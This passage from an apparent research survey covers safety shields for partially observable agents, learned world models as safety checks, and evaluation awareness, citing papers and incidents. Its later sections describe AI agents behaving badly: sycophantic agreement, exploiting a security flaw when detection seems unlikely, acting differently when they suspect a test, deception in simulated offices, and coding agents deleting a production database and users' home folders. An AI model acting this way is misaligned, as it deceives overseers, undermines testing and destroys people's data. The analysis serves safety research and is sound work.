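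A guarantee carries over to the world if the agent's beliefs are *calibrated*, even if the agent doesn't know its state. Calibrated means that when the agent gives heavy traffic a probability of 2.6 percent, traffic is heavy 2.6 percent of the time. Bayes' rule produces calibrated beliefs if the transition model, the observation model and the starting belief are all correct.

### Four ways to write the prohibition

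The original ban forbids driving at normal speed in heavy traffic. There are at least four ways to apply it to a belief.

| Rule | Calculation after a "light" reading | Normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the action by the likeliest state | Light traffic is likeliest, at 97.4 percent | Permitted |
| Keep the probability of a violation at or below 5 percent | 2.6 percent | Permitted |
| Keep the expected penalty at or below 0.25, with a penalty of 5 per violation | 0.026 × 5 = 0.13 | Permitted |
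| Forbid any action that is wrong in a possible state | Heavy traffic is possible | Forbidden |

An ordinary shield that takes its state from an image classifier checks actions against only the most likely state. It doesn't account for how sure the agent is, so it would still permit normal speed if the probability of heavy traffic were 49 percent.

The two caps correspond to two established kinds of planning problem. *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) distinguishes constrained POMDPs, which limit an expected cost, from chance-constrained POMDPs, which limit the probability of breaking a constraint. If every violation carries a penalty of 5, limiting the expected penalty to 0.25 is the same as capping the probability of a violation at 5 percent. The two caps differ when some violations are worse than others. If the designers set the penalty at 20 on roads beside a nursery,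 the expected penalty after a "light" reading is 0.51, which exceeds the limit, so the car has to slow down even though the probability of a violation is still 2.6 percent.

Only the possible-state rule keeps the ban absolute. With this camera, it also forbids normal speed on every trip, because no number of "light" readings can reduce the probability of heavy traffic to zero. The likeliest-state rule and the 5 percent cap both allow normal speed after every "light" reading, so the car still breaks the original ban on 2 percent of trips.

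A softer method adjusts how often the agent takes each action instead of blocking any. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) multiply the probability of choosing each action by the probability that it is safe, then rescale the results to add up to 1. If a policy chooses normal speed 90 percent of the time, and normal speed is safe with probability 0.18 after a "heavy" reading, the adjusted policy still chooses it 62 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues prove that the adjusted policy is always at least as safe as the original, and they add a training penalty for unsafe choices, but neither the adjustment nor the penalty enforces a limit.

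### A belief that is right only on average

A cap on the probability of a violation applies to the probability in the agent's belief, which may not be the true one. Suppose again that heavy traffic has a probability of 0.5 on the quarter of trips made at school hours and 0.1 on the rest, which averages to the model's 0.2. At school hours, the correct figure after a "light" reading is

(0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5) = 0.05 / 0.525 ≈ 0.095.

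The car still calculates 0.026 because its model leaves out the time of day. It therefore meets the 5 percent cap by its own calculation, but the real probability is almost twice that. With this camera, the car actually meets the cap only when the true probability of heavy traffic is at most one third.

An audit of the whole day would not reveal the problem, because the 2.6 percent that the car calculates is exactly the average over all "light" readings. But that figure is too low during school hours and too high at other times, when the correct figure is about 1.2 percent. If the designers add the time of day to the state, the cap makes the car drive slowly during school hours and lets it drive normally after a "light" reading at other times. Violations then fall from 2 percent of trips to 0.75 percent.

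Errors in the observation model have the same effect. If the camera misses heavy traffic 25 percent of the time instead of 10, the correct figure with the original traffic is 6.2 percent. The car again breaks the cap, and nothing in its belief shows the violation.

Neither error affects the possible-state rule. It uses no probabilities, so it fails only if the model excludes something that can happen.

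### A cap that rewards not looking

Even with a correct model, a cap on each belief can give the agent a reason to avoid information. On a quieter road, for example, heavy traffic has a probability of 4 percent. Before setting its speed, the car can choose to run a check that takes no time and always shows the true traffic level. The cap is again 5 percent, and the planner maximizes how often the car drives at normal speed.

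- If the car skips the check, its belief in heavy traffic stays at 4 percent. This is below the cap, so it may drive at normal speed on every trip, and it breaks the ban on 4 percent of them.
- If the car makes the check, it finds heavy traffic on 4 percent of trips. Its belief is then 100 percent and it must slow down. It never breaks the ban, but it drives at normal speed on only 96 percent of trips.

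The planner therefore skips a free check that would prevent every violation. A detector that revealed only half of the crowds and never raised a false alarm would even suit it better than a perfect one, because the car would have to slow down on 2 percent of trips instead of 4.

Operations researchers have known about this ordering for half a century. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example with a cap on the probability of violating a constraint, in which imperfect information had a negative value and perfect information was worth even less. One response is to replace the cap with a penalty for each violation. If a violation counts as ten lost minutes and normal speed saves one minute, skipping the check is worth 1 − 0.04 × 10 = 0.6 minutes per trip and making it is worth 0.96, so the planner checks. But replacing the cap changes the moral rule. *Response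 to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"* argues that the version with a utility function is not equivalent to the capped problem, so its sensible results do not refute Blau's example. Nau, in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, also uses a numerical example to show how hard it is to explain the value of information within the capped problem.

The agent has an incentive to skip the check only where its belief without the check is already below the cap. With a cap of 1 percent, a car that skipped the check on this road would have to drive slowly on every trip, so the planner would always check. It would still have a reason not to check on a road where the probability of heavy traffic was 0.5 percent.

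### A limit on the whole policy

Designers can instead limit the expected number of violations over the whole policy, as the 2021 principle of duties does with penalties. Checking never makes such a limit harder to meet, because the car can ignore the result and do what it would have done without the check, with the same expected violations. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) draws the same distinction for agents that plan for the worst case over a set of probabilities. Free information cannot hurt them if they are allowed to ignore it, but it can have a negative value if they must act on it. A cap on each belief forces the agent to act on what it learns, because a car that has seen the crowd is no longer allowed to drive as if it hadn't.

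A whole-policy limit of 5 percent allows the car to ignore the result of its check. The car may see a crowd and still drive through it at normal speed, because this happens on only 4 percent of trips.

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rover choosing between two tunnels in a cave. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 50 percent chance of being rocky, and driving over rocks costs 10 in wheel damage. The limit on expected cost is 5. The rover's sensor is right 80 percent of the time, so the expected cost of tunnel A is 0.8 × 10 = 8 after a "rocky" reading and 0.2 × 10 = 2 after a "not rocky" reading. The optimal policy takes tunnel A even after a "rocky" reading, which the paper calls "stochastic self-destruction". The policy still meets the limit because the two readings are equally likely and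 the average of 8 and 2 is exactly 5.

Their alternative requires that, after every possible history, the expected cost so far plus the expected cost still to come be at most 5. In a simplified version of the cave problem, this lowers the best achievable reward from 12 to 10. In a larger tunnel test, a standard planner for whole-policy limits exceeded its remaining cost allowance in 50 percent of trials, or 31 percent when it replanned at every step. Ho and colleagues' planner never exceeded its allowance, but its average reward was 1.03, compared with 1.61 for the standard planner without replanning.

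Their rule prevents the rover from knowingly exceeding the limit, but it also brings back the incentive to avoid taking readings. In their example the rover gets the reading automatically, but if it could cross tunnel A without one, the expected cost would be 5 and the rule would allow the crossing. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) also enforces its safety requirement from every belief in the planning tree, not only the starting one. It notes that nobody has settled how strict the threshold should be at each depth of the tree, and uses the same value throughout.

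Combining the two kinds of limit helps only partly. Suppose the designers allow at most a 1 percent chance of violation over the whole policy and at most 5 percent in each belief on the 4 percent road. The car may no longer drive through a crowd it has seen, but the planner's best policy is still to skip the check on a quarter of trips, which uses up the entire 1 percent. The designers could fix this directly by requiring the car to check whenever a check is available. They would then have to list the available checks and decide how much delay each is worth. This rule also treats avoidable ignorance as a fault in its own right, and whether it is one depends on the standard of wrongdoing one accepts.

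### Shielding with intervals for perception errors

A cap on each belief is only as reliable as the observation model used to compute that belief, and designers usually have to estimate the model from labelled examples. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) build a shield that allows for uncertainty in those estimates. They assume that the transition probabilities are known, whereas robust shielding allows for uncertain transition probabilities but assumes that the state is known.

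The method starts by replacing each perception error rate with a Clopper–Pearson interval. For the school road, designers might label 100 images of heavy traffic, of which the camera reports 10 as light, and 100 images of light traffic, of which it reports 95 as light. The 95 percent intervals for a "light" report are then 4.9 to 17.6 percent in heavy traffic and 88.7 to 98.4 percent in light traffic. (The full method widens them, as robust shielding does, to reach a chosen overall confidence λ.)

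The agent now has a set of beliefs instead of one. The probability of heavy traffic after a "light" reading is highest if the camera misses heavy traffic as often as the intervals allow and recognises light traffic as rarely as they allow:

(0.176 × 0.2) / (0.176 × 0.2 + 0.887 × 0.8) ≈ 0.047.

The opposite extreme gives 0.012, so the set ranges from 1.2 to 4.7 percent. After a second "light" reading, it ranges from about 0.06 to 1 percent.

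With many states, the exact set becomes too complicated to track, because its number of corner points can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Scarbro and Mangal so enclose it in a simpler set, defined only by a lower and an upper limit on each state's probability. After every observation, they solve one linear program for each limit. The simpler set contains every belief the agent could have, and usually some that it could not, so the method is conservative.

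To test an action, the shield uses a list of the actions that would be allowed in each state if perception were perfect. It permits action a if

min Σ b(s) · 1[a is allowed in s] ≥ β, where the minimum is over all beliefs b in the set.

The bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, so the sum is the probability, according to belief b, that the action is allowed in the agent's actual state. With β = 0.95, the shield lets the car drive at normal speed after a "light" reading because the worst-case probability is 0.953. If the designers had labelled only 40 images of each kind, with the same proportions of errors, the upper limit for heavy traffic would have been 6.6 percent and the shield would have blocked normal speed.

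The guarantee covers H steps, starting from a safe state. Let γ be the lowest probability of remaining among the safe states after an action that the perfect-perception list allows. With probability at least λ over the labelled data,

P(safe for H steps) ≥ (βγ)ᴴ.

The proof considers one step at a time. If the intervals contain the true error rates, the set contains the agent's correct belief, so any action the shield permits is truly allowed with probability at least β. A truly allowed action keeps the agent safe with probability at least γ. Each step therefore preserves safety with probability at least βγ, and multiplying over H steps gives the bound.

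The bound falls quickly as the number of steps grows. With β = 0.95 and γ = 1, it is 0.36 for 20 steps. To guarantee 95 percent safety over 20 steps, the designers would need a β of about 0.997, and few readings are clear enough to meet that.

### What the interval shield achieved

Scarbro and Mangal tested the shield in simulation. In TaxiNet, an aircraft has to follow the centreline of a taxiway for 20 steps, and the error rates come from a real vision system. The model has 16 states and 16 possible readings. In Obstacle, an agent has to move around a grid for 25 steps without hitting anything. This model has 50 states but only three possible readings, so each reading fits many positions. A run is "stuck" if the shield blocks every action.

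The comparison includes a shield that keeps a single belief and calculates it as if the estimated error rates were exact. Each figure comes from 200 runs, with true error rates drawn at random from within the intervals.

| Test | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | Interval | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| TaxiNet | Single belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Obstacle | Interval | 5.5% | 80.5% | 14% |
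| Obstacle | Single belief | 16% | 52.5% | 31.5% |

The TaxiNet result is weaker than it looks. The table reports each shield at the threshold β that produced its fewest failures, which was 0.90 for the interval shield and 0.95 for the single-belief shield. At 0.95, the interval shield failed in 34 percent of runs, almost as often as the single-belief shield. A stricter threshold should not cause more failures, so part of the interval shield's advantage at 0.90 may be luck, since that threshold was chosen for having the fewest failures (an effect known as the optimizer's curse).

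On Obstacle, with both shields using a threshold of 0.95, the interval shield had fewer failures than the single-belief shield, and the difference is too large to put down to chance. Most of the difference comes from the interval shield blocking more runs. Among runs that did not get stuck, 28 percent failed with the interval shield and 34 percent with the single-belief shield. The interval shield also finished fewer than half as many runs safely. Whether it is an improvement depends on what happens to a stuck agent. A car that can pull over safely loses some time, but an aircraft that stops on an active taxiway may create a new danger.

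At β = 0.95, the formal guarantee was that at least 36 percent of TaxiNet runs and 28 percent of Obstacle runs would avoid failure. The observed figures were 66 and 94 percent, so the bound is correct but too loose to be much help in predicting how the system will perform.

Computing time also limits the method. A TaxiNet decision took 83 milliseconds, compared with about 9 microseconds when tracking a single belief, and the method was too slow for the two larger test problems, which had 82 and 344 states. A version that needs less computation tracks 500 sampled beliefs instead of the enclosing set. It failed in 26.5 percent of TaxiNet runs and got stuck in another 26.5 percent, but it has no guarantee because the samples may not include the worst belief.

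### Support-based shields

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) applies the possible-state rule. Its shield tracks the *belief support*, the set of states with a probability above zero. After each action, the shield finds every state the agent could have reached from the current set and removes those that could not have produced the new reading. It permits an action only if, whatever the next reading, the agent will still have a guaranteed way to avoid the forbidden states.

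Designers don't need to know the probabilities to enforce an absolute ban, even when the agent cannot see which state it is in. Carr and colleagues prove that a shield against forbidden states remains valid as long as the model includes every transition that is possible in the real world. If the shield must also ensure that the agent eventually reaches a goal, the model must include those transitions and no others, because a path that exists only in the model could make an unreachable goal look reachable. Both results assume that the model is right about which readings each state can produce.

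The shield discards probabilities, so it treats a state with a probability of one in ten thousand like one with a probability of a half. On TaxiNet, Scarbro and Mangal found that no policy could guarantee avoiding failure, so the shield had no safe set to keep the aircraft in. It blocked 91 percent of runs, and the other 9 percent failed. On Obstacle, it got stuck in 99 percent of runs. But on a pole-balancing task with as many readings as states, it never got stuck, and 98.5 percent of runs finished safely.

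### Conformal shields

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) handles perception errors differently, using *conformal prediction* to make a classifier output a set of possible states instead of a single state. The designers use labelled calibration images to adjust how readily the classifier adds states to the set, so that the set contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. The shield then permits an action only if it is allowed in every state in the set. The designers need no model of how the camera works, and the shield does not carry a belief about the state from one step to the next.

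The 95 percent coverage is an average over the situations in the calibration data. Suppose 80 percent of the calibration trips on the school road met light traffic. A classifier could include the true state every time in light traffic but wrongly rule out heavy traffic on a quarter of the trips that met it, and its coverage would still be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 95 percent. At school hours, when half the trips meet heavy traffic, coverage would fall to 87.5 percent.

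The promise holds only if the images the agent receives in use come from the same distribution as the calibration images. The shield can break this condition by blocking actions, which changes where the agent goes and what its camera records. Scarbro and colleagues have therefore not established a safety guarantee for the shielded agent, even for a single step. They suggest repeatedly collecting new calibration data with the shield running and recalibrating, but leave open whether this would secure the guarantee.

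Scarbro and Mangal compared the conformal and interval shields on a simulated version of TaxiNet. At its most cautious setting, the conformal shield failed in 12.5 percent of runs and got stuck in 85.5 percent. The interval shield failed in 32 percent and got stuck in 46 percent. At a more permissive setting, the conformal shield never got stuck but failed in 75 percent of runs. The comparison used the same error rates for calibration and testing, so it did not measure how either method performs when conditions change.

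### What each shield assumes about deployment

The car may meet heavy traffic more or less often on the road than in the data, or its camera may misread a larger or smaller share of it.

| Shield | If heavy traffic is more common than in the data | If the camera misses heavy traffic more often |
|---|---|---|
| Single belief | Safe only if the transition model and starting belief reflect the change | The belief is wrong |
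| Interval | Safe only if the transition model and starting belief reflect the change | The guarantee holds if the new rate is within the interval |
| Support-based | No effect | No effect, unless the model counts the misreading as impossible |
| Conformal | Coverage can fall below the stated level | Coverage can fall below the stated level |

If the car starts using busier streets that its model describes correctly, the interval shield's Bayes update accounts for the heavier traffic, and the error intervals still apply because they are calculated separately for each traffic level. The shield gives no protection if the streets themselves have changed. At school hours, it would put the probability of heavy traffic after a "light" reading at no more than 4.7 percent and let the car drive at normal speed, although the true figure is 9.5 percent. More labelled images would not help, because the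 error is in the traffic probability and the images are only used to measure the camera's errors.

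## When the agent learns its own model of the world

Engineers wrote most of the models discussed so far, so a reviewer can read their lists of states. An agent can instead learn a world model, or simulator, from past experience. Such a model may have no readable list of states and no moral labels. The agent's behaviour also affects what it learns, because it gets data only about the actions it takes.

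### No list of states to read

Many world models compress everything the agent has observed into a set of numbers, the *latent state*, and predict how those numbers will change after each action. Training determines what the numbers represent. As *Towards Safe World Models* points out, two histories of observations can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something the agent needs to know to act safely. If a delivery robot is rewarded for arriving on time, its model may represent a sleeping dog and a cushion as the same small bump. Its designers then have no separate state for the dog that they could label as forbidden, and they can't discover the problem by inspecting the model.

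Some systems leave out such details by design. MuZero, which plans by searching through possible moves, learns only what it needs to predict rewards and choose well, and never reconstructs what it observed. World models that generate video are easier to inspect, but a realistic video can still get the physics wrong.

Repairing a world model may not correct the agent's behavior. Some agents learn a policy from sequences of events that the world model generates, then act without consulting the model again. The policy can keep errors that the model had before the repair.

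### The best-fitting wrong model

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, use a theory from economics to describe an agent that learns from its own actions but can't represent the truth. Their description has four parts:

- The *true process* Q gives the actual probability Q(y | a) of each consequence y after action a. The agent does not know Q.
- The *model class* is the set of processes Q_θ that the agent can represent, one for each value of a parameter θ. The agent is misspecified if this set does not contain Q.
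- The *best-fitting model* is the member of the class closest to Q, averaged over the actions the agent actually takes.
- The *optimal action* is the one with the highest expected utility under the best-fitting model.

They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same:

D(a) = Σ Q(y | a) · ln[ Q(y | a) / Q_θ(y | a) ], summing over all consequences y.

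If the agent takes action a with frequency π(a), the best-fitting model minimises Σ π(a) · D(a) over all actions. An action the agent never takes has zero weight, so the model can be completely wrong about it and still fit best.

The agent's actions determine its data, the data determine its model, and the model determines its next actions. An action is a *Berk–Nash equilibrium* if it is optimal under the model that best fits the data it produces. An agent in such an equilibrium can keep learning forever without changing its actions.

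### An agent that learns to agree

Xu and colleagues apply this to *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. A user makes a false claim, and the agent either agrees with it or corrects it. The user then either approves of the answer or doesn't, and the agent's goal is to get approval. Let p_S be the true probability of approval after agreeing and p_H the probability after an honest correction.

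The agent's model has only one parameter. It predicts approval with probability θ for agreeing and 1 − θ for correcting. The agent can therefore believe that users reward agreement or that they reward accuracy, but it can't represent users who usually approve of both. If it agrees a share π_S of the time, the best-fitting value is

θ* = π_S · p_S + (1 − π_S) · (1 − p_H),

and the agent prefers to agree whenever θ* is above 0.5.

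Suppose users approve 60 percent of the time when an agent agrees with them and 80 percent of the time when it corrects them. Correcting them is then the better choice, even if the agent's only objective is approval.

- If the agent always agrees, θ* is 0.6. It expects approval for 60 percent of agreements, which is right, and for 40 percent of corrections, which is half the true figure. It keeps agreeing.
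- If the agent always corrects, θ* is 0.2. It expects approval for 80 percent of corrections, which is right, and for 20 percent of agreements, which is a third of the true figure. It keeps correcting.

Both habits are equilibria. In each case, the agent's model fits all its data perfectly and is wrong only about the action the agent never takes.

A little experimentation doesn't help. If the agent corrects one user in ten, θ* is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56, so it expects approval for only 44 percent of corrections, even though users approved 80 percent of those it made. This happens because the model has to fit both actions with one number, and agreements make up most of the data. In this example, the agent would have to correct more than a quarter of users before its model predicted more approval for correcting than for agreeing.

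If users rarely approve of either answer, the theory predicts that the agent will keep switching between them forever. With approval rates of 20 percent for agreeing and 40 percent for correcting, an agent that always agrees comes to expect 80 percent approval for correcting, so it switches. After a long run of corrections, it expects 60 percent approval for agreeing and switches back.

Honest correction is the only behaviour that can persist if p_H is above 0.5 and p_S is below it. For an agent that knew the true approval rates, p_H > p_S would be enough. Xu and colleagues attribute this difference to misspecification, but the second agent also knows the approval rates for actions it has never tried. An agent with a separate parameter for each action could also get stuck if it always agreed, since it would have no data about corrections. Misspecification explains why the agent in the example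 stays stuck even after trying both actions.

The same mathematics covers hallucination, if "agree" is replaced with a fluent falsehood and "correct" with a hesitant truth.

Xu and colleagues use the theory to criticise Guaranteed Safe AI, an earlier proposal to verify an agent's policy against a world model and a safety specification, for not allowing for the possibility that the model is flawed. They instead call a system safe only if every action that can persist under its learning process is safe. This standard is stronger, but designers who don't know the true process Q usually can't check it, because which actions can persist generally depends on Q.

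### Beliefs that evidence cannot change

In one case, designers don't need to know Q. Suppose an agent finds a security flaw. It earns 10 points for reporting the flaw or 100 for exploiting it without being caught, and it loses 100 if caught. If it believes the probability of being caught is θ, exploiting has an expected value of 100 − 200θ, which is more than the 10 points for reporting when θ is below 0.45.

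Suppose the agent can believe only values of θ within a fixed range. After enough attempts, it settles on the true probability or, if that is outside the range, on the nearest end. An agent limited to 0 to 10 percent will keep exploiting the flaw even if it is caught every time, because it never believes the risk is above 10 percent and so always expects at least 80 points. An agent limited to 90 to 100 percent never exploits it, even if nobody is watching. With a range of 10 to 60 percent, an agent that starts out pessimistic reports every flaw, so it never gets evidence that could rule out a more optimistic belief, under which it would exploit the next flaw.

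Xu and colleagues therefore recommend designing agents that are unable to believe the risk is low. This works in the example, but only by making the agent's model wrong wherever detection is rare. The agent reports the flaw because it expects to be caught, and its utility function doesn't penalize the exploit itself. A shield that blocked the exploit would have the same effect without requiring a false belief.

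### What the experiments on six model families show

Xu and colleagues tested both predictions on six language models: Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. In the sycophancy experiment, a user made a false claim, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose AGREE or CORRECT. Each choice had a fixed probability of scoring 1 rather than 0. The researchers tried 100 combinations of the two probabilities, with ten runs of 50 steps for each combination. The model saw its last ten interactions, and the researchers measured its behaviour over the last fifth of each run.

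The results had the predicted pattern. But the experiment recorded only the models' choices, not their beliefs, and an agent without the single-parameter model could make similar choices. Suppose an agent estimates the two approval rates separately, remembers ten interactions, and assumes a 50 percent approval rate for any action missing from its memory.

| Approval rates | What the language models did | What the agent with separate estimates would do |
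|---|---|---|
| Low for agreeing, high for correcting | Almost always corrected | Give up agreeing and stay with correcting |
| High for agreeing, low for correcting | Almost always agreed | Give up correcting and stay with agreeing |
| High for both | Varied widely | Often stay with the action it happened to start with |
| Low for both | Switched most often | Return to each action after forgetting how badly it went |

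The instructions also make it hard to tell whether the model confused approval with accuracy. They told the model to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" and to look at what had earned it in the past. Even a model that had correctly learned that the earth is round could choose AGREE because it was following those instructions. Xu and colleagues assume that earlier training gave the models the one-parameter view of users, but the experiment does not test this. A more direct test would show a model a record in which users mostly approved of both answers, then ask for the probability of approval for each. Under the one-parameter view, the two probabilities must add up to 100 percent.

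The security experiment is weaker evidence about beliefs, because the researchers wrote the beliefs into the prompts. They told the overconfident agent that it put the risk below 10 percent and that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". It exploited the flaw nearly every time, even when it was certain to be caught. The pessimistic agent's prompt put the risk above 90 percent and also made safety the agent's highest priority, which changed its goals as well as its beliefs. That agent almost never exploited the flaw, even at zero risk. A third agent, told to keep its estimate between 10 and 60 percent, exploited the flaw less as the risk rose, but often didn't stop completely above the 45 percent threshold. These results show that the models followed instructions to act on a fixed belief, not that ordinary training produces beliefs that evidence can't change.

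### Checking actions with a learned model

Developers can also use a learned world model as a safety check. Before an agent runs a command, the world model predicts the result, and the agent runs the command only if the predicted result looks harmless. Qwen-AgentWorld, a text-based world model released in June 2026, can simulate seven kinds of environment, including a command-line terminal. This check is more flexible than a shield computed from a handwritten model, because nobody has to list the states.

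*False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a world model can fail. A script has to delete leftover build files from a project's workspace. It finds the workspace through a variable called GITHUB_WORKSPACE, which GitHub's automated build service normally sets to the project's folder. The world model assumes that the variable is set and predicts that the command will delete only the build files. On the agent's actual machine, the variable is not set. The shell replaces an unset variable with nothing, so the path leads to /bin instead of a folder inside the workspace, and the command deletes some of the system's own programs.

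The world model correctly predicts what the command does when the variable is set, but it is wrong about the machine's current state, so the known-state condition fails. The check is also weak because it considers only the predicted outcome in the most likely state, instead of everything that could happen. A rule requiring the command to be harmless whether or not the variable was set would have blocked it.

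More training can reduce such mistakes but not eliminate them. Imgrund and colleagues give three reasons. First, no program can predict the running time of every other program. In one of their examples, a world model may recall the correct answer to a calculation and predict that it will take less than thirty seconds, when the real calculation is still running after an hour. Second, some programs depend on chance, such as which of several processes finishes first, and the world model predicts only one of the possible results. Third, software changes after training ends, so the world model has no information about new options and settings. They also found that attackers can cause wrong predictions, with success rates of up to 95 percent in some categories.

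The check adds little if the agent and the world model share a blind spot. If both learned mainly from scripts written for GitHub's build service, both may expect the variable to be set. *Towards Safe World Models* notes that the value of a simulated evaluation depends partly on how independent the evaluator is of the system it evaluates.

### Whether the model caused the bad decision

After a bad decision, engineers need to know whether to improve the world model or the way the agent uses it. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, define the two contributions by imagining the same planning procedure with the true model instead of the learned one. Let J* be the best achievable return, J° the return the procedure would achieve with the true model, and Ĵ the true return it achieves with the learned model. The total loss then splits into two parts:

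J* − Ĵ = (J* − J°) + (J° − Ĵ).

The planning procedure causes the first part, and the model's errors cause the second. The second part can be negative, because an error sometimes happens to help a poor planner.

Zhu and colleagues prove that no amount of data from the agent's ordinary operation is always enough to separate the two. A simple case shows why. A car can take one of three roads, but its planner considers only the first two. The world model predicts a penalty of 5 on the first road and 6 on the second, so the car always takes the first and always incurs a penalty of 5, exactly as predicted. Two different worlds fit this record:

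- The second road really has a penalty of 0. With the true model, the planner would have chosen it, so the model's error caused the whole loss.
- The second road really has a penalty of 6, and the third has a penalty of 0. The planner would have taken the first road even with the true model, so its limited search caused the whole loss.

The world model's predictions were perfect for everything the car did, but the model may still have caused the bad choice by being wrong about the roads the car didn't take. Engineers can find out only by testing those roads. In the worst case, any estimate of the planner's share of the loss based on the car's record alone has an expected error of at least half the total loss.

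A model's average accuracy also doesn't determine whether it leads to the right decisions. A tiny error can reverse the ranking of two almost equally good actions, while a model can predict the wrong colour for every passing car without affecting any decision.

Zhu and colleagues therefore test individual decisions instead of the whole model. The agent starts with a reference behaviour and adopts a new one only if

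S − B − ξ > 0,

where S is the estimated advantage of the new behaviour according to the world model, B is a bound on the error that the world model could introduce into this comparison, and ξ is a bound on the error in the estimate S. If S is 2, B is 1.2 and ξ is 0.3, the agent adopts the new behaviour. If B is 1.9, it keeps the old one and collects more evidence about the world model. The amount of evidence needed grows with the inverse square of the advantage, so confirming an improvement half as large takes about four times as much data.

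The rule was tested on three benchmarks in which language models have to call software tools correctly. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average success rate was 63 percent without a world model, 51 percent when the agent always relied on one, and 92 percent with the rule. With Qwen3-8B, the figures were 74, 51 and 92 percent. Always relying on the world model therefore lowered the average success rate for both models, although it helped Llama slightly on two of the three benchmarks.

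These benchmarks measure task success, not compliance with a moral rule. The guarantee is also relative to the reference behaviour. If the reference behaviour breaks a ban on one trip in ten, a certified improvement may still break it on one trip in twenty. If the return leaves out a harm, a certified change can make that harm more common.

### Agents that think they are being tested

Language-model agents may also have to work out whether their situation is real. Developers often test them in simulated offices with invented colleagues, and an agent that suspects a test may conclude that its actions can't hurt anyone. Whether the office is real is then a hidden part of the state. Suppose deleting a colleague's only copy of a file carries a penalty of 10 in a real office and 0 in a test. An agent that is 95 percent sure it is in a test calculates an expected penalty of 0.5. That is within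 a tolerance of 1, so the deletion complies on the agent's model, even though the colleague loses the file if the office is real.

Such beliefs also make test results less informative. Suppose an agent recognises 95 percent of tests and may behave differently when it thinks a situation is real. If it passes 1,000 tests without a violation, only about 50 of them show what it does when it believes the consequences are real, and the testers don't know which 50. By the rule of three, 50 clean tests give an upper bound of about 6 percent on the violation rate in such situations, whereas 1,000 would give a bound of 0.3 percent.

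An agent's belief that it is being tested can make it behave better or worse. *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a study of whether agents will help to cover up crimes, cites earlier experiments in which models acted on human values only when they thought they were under evaluation. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a reproduction of a real incident, the model GLM 5.2 concluded that its task was an artificial test of capability, which led it to try solutions outside the scope of the task. The paper does not treat such beliefs as the main explanation for the behaviour it observed. It also notes that OpenAI's agents recognised a well-known public evaluation during the original incident, so an agent can be right that its task is a test and still cause a real incident.

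Researchers usually measure these beliefs by counting the statements that express them. *Trilemma* (2026) examined seven open-weight models acting as the agents of five employees in a simulated company, which gave 350 cases. In 90 of them, or 26 percent, the agent expressed suspicion that it was being evaluated. In another 38, it treated the environment as simulated but did not express that suspicion, and in the remaining 222 it mentioned neither. Deception differed slightly between these groups, mostly because each had a different mix of models. If some models are both more suspicious and more deceptive than others, suspicion and deception will occur together even if neither causes the other.

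An agent's stated belief can differ from the belief that guides its actions. Some of the 222 silent agents may have suspected a test without mentioning it. An agent may also voice suspicion because it suits a role. When *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) gave a language model different characters to play, the character written to be wary of exploitation was the most vocal in its suspicion. This result is only suggestive, since each character answered each question once, in a single long conversation.

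Asking an agent whether it is being tested can make it believe that it is. *I must delete the evidence* added a sentence asking models to state whether they were in an evaluation or in real use. Claude Sonnet 4 consistently said it was in an evaluation, and GPT-5.2 said so in seven of ten runs and was unsure in three. But in the transcripts, models treated the question itself as a sign of a test. Their answers therefore don't establish what they believed in the main experiment, which didn't include the question. A better method is to vary the signs of a test while keeping the possible harm the same, and compare what the agent does without asking what it believes.

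### Damage from a wrong assumption

Software developers often test changes on a copy of their system, called *staging*, before making them on *production*, the system customers use. An agent that mistakes production for staging can do serious damage while complying, according to its own model, with a rule against harming production.

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it ran into an obstacle during a routine task in the staging environment. It then sent a single request to the hosting company, Railway, that deleted the database and all the backups stored with it. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production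 Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage and significant data loss.

When the founder, Jeremy Crane, asked for an explanation, the agent wrote, "I guessed instead of verifying" (quoted in the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *wipe your own code now with agentic ai*). This is a plausible account of the error, but not a record of what the agent believed at the time. A language model can write such an explanation from the outcome alone.

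The evidence of a mistaken assumption is better for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, because the actions themselves point to one. In July, Willison (2026) published a statement by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux about a handful of reports that the model had unexpectedly deleted files. Most commonly, the model had tried to redefine HOME, the variable that holds the location of the user's personal folder, to point to a temporary folder. It then deleted the real personal folder by mistake. An agent that meant to delete the user's files would have had no reason to redefine the variable first. The error closely resembles the example in *False Prophets*, because in both a command is harmless only if a variable has the value the model assumes.

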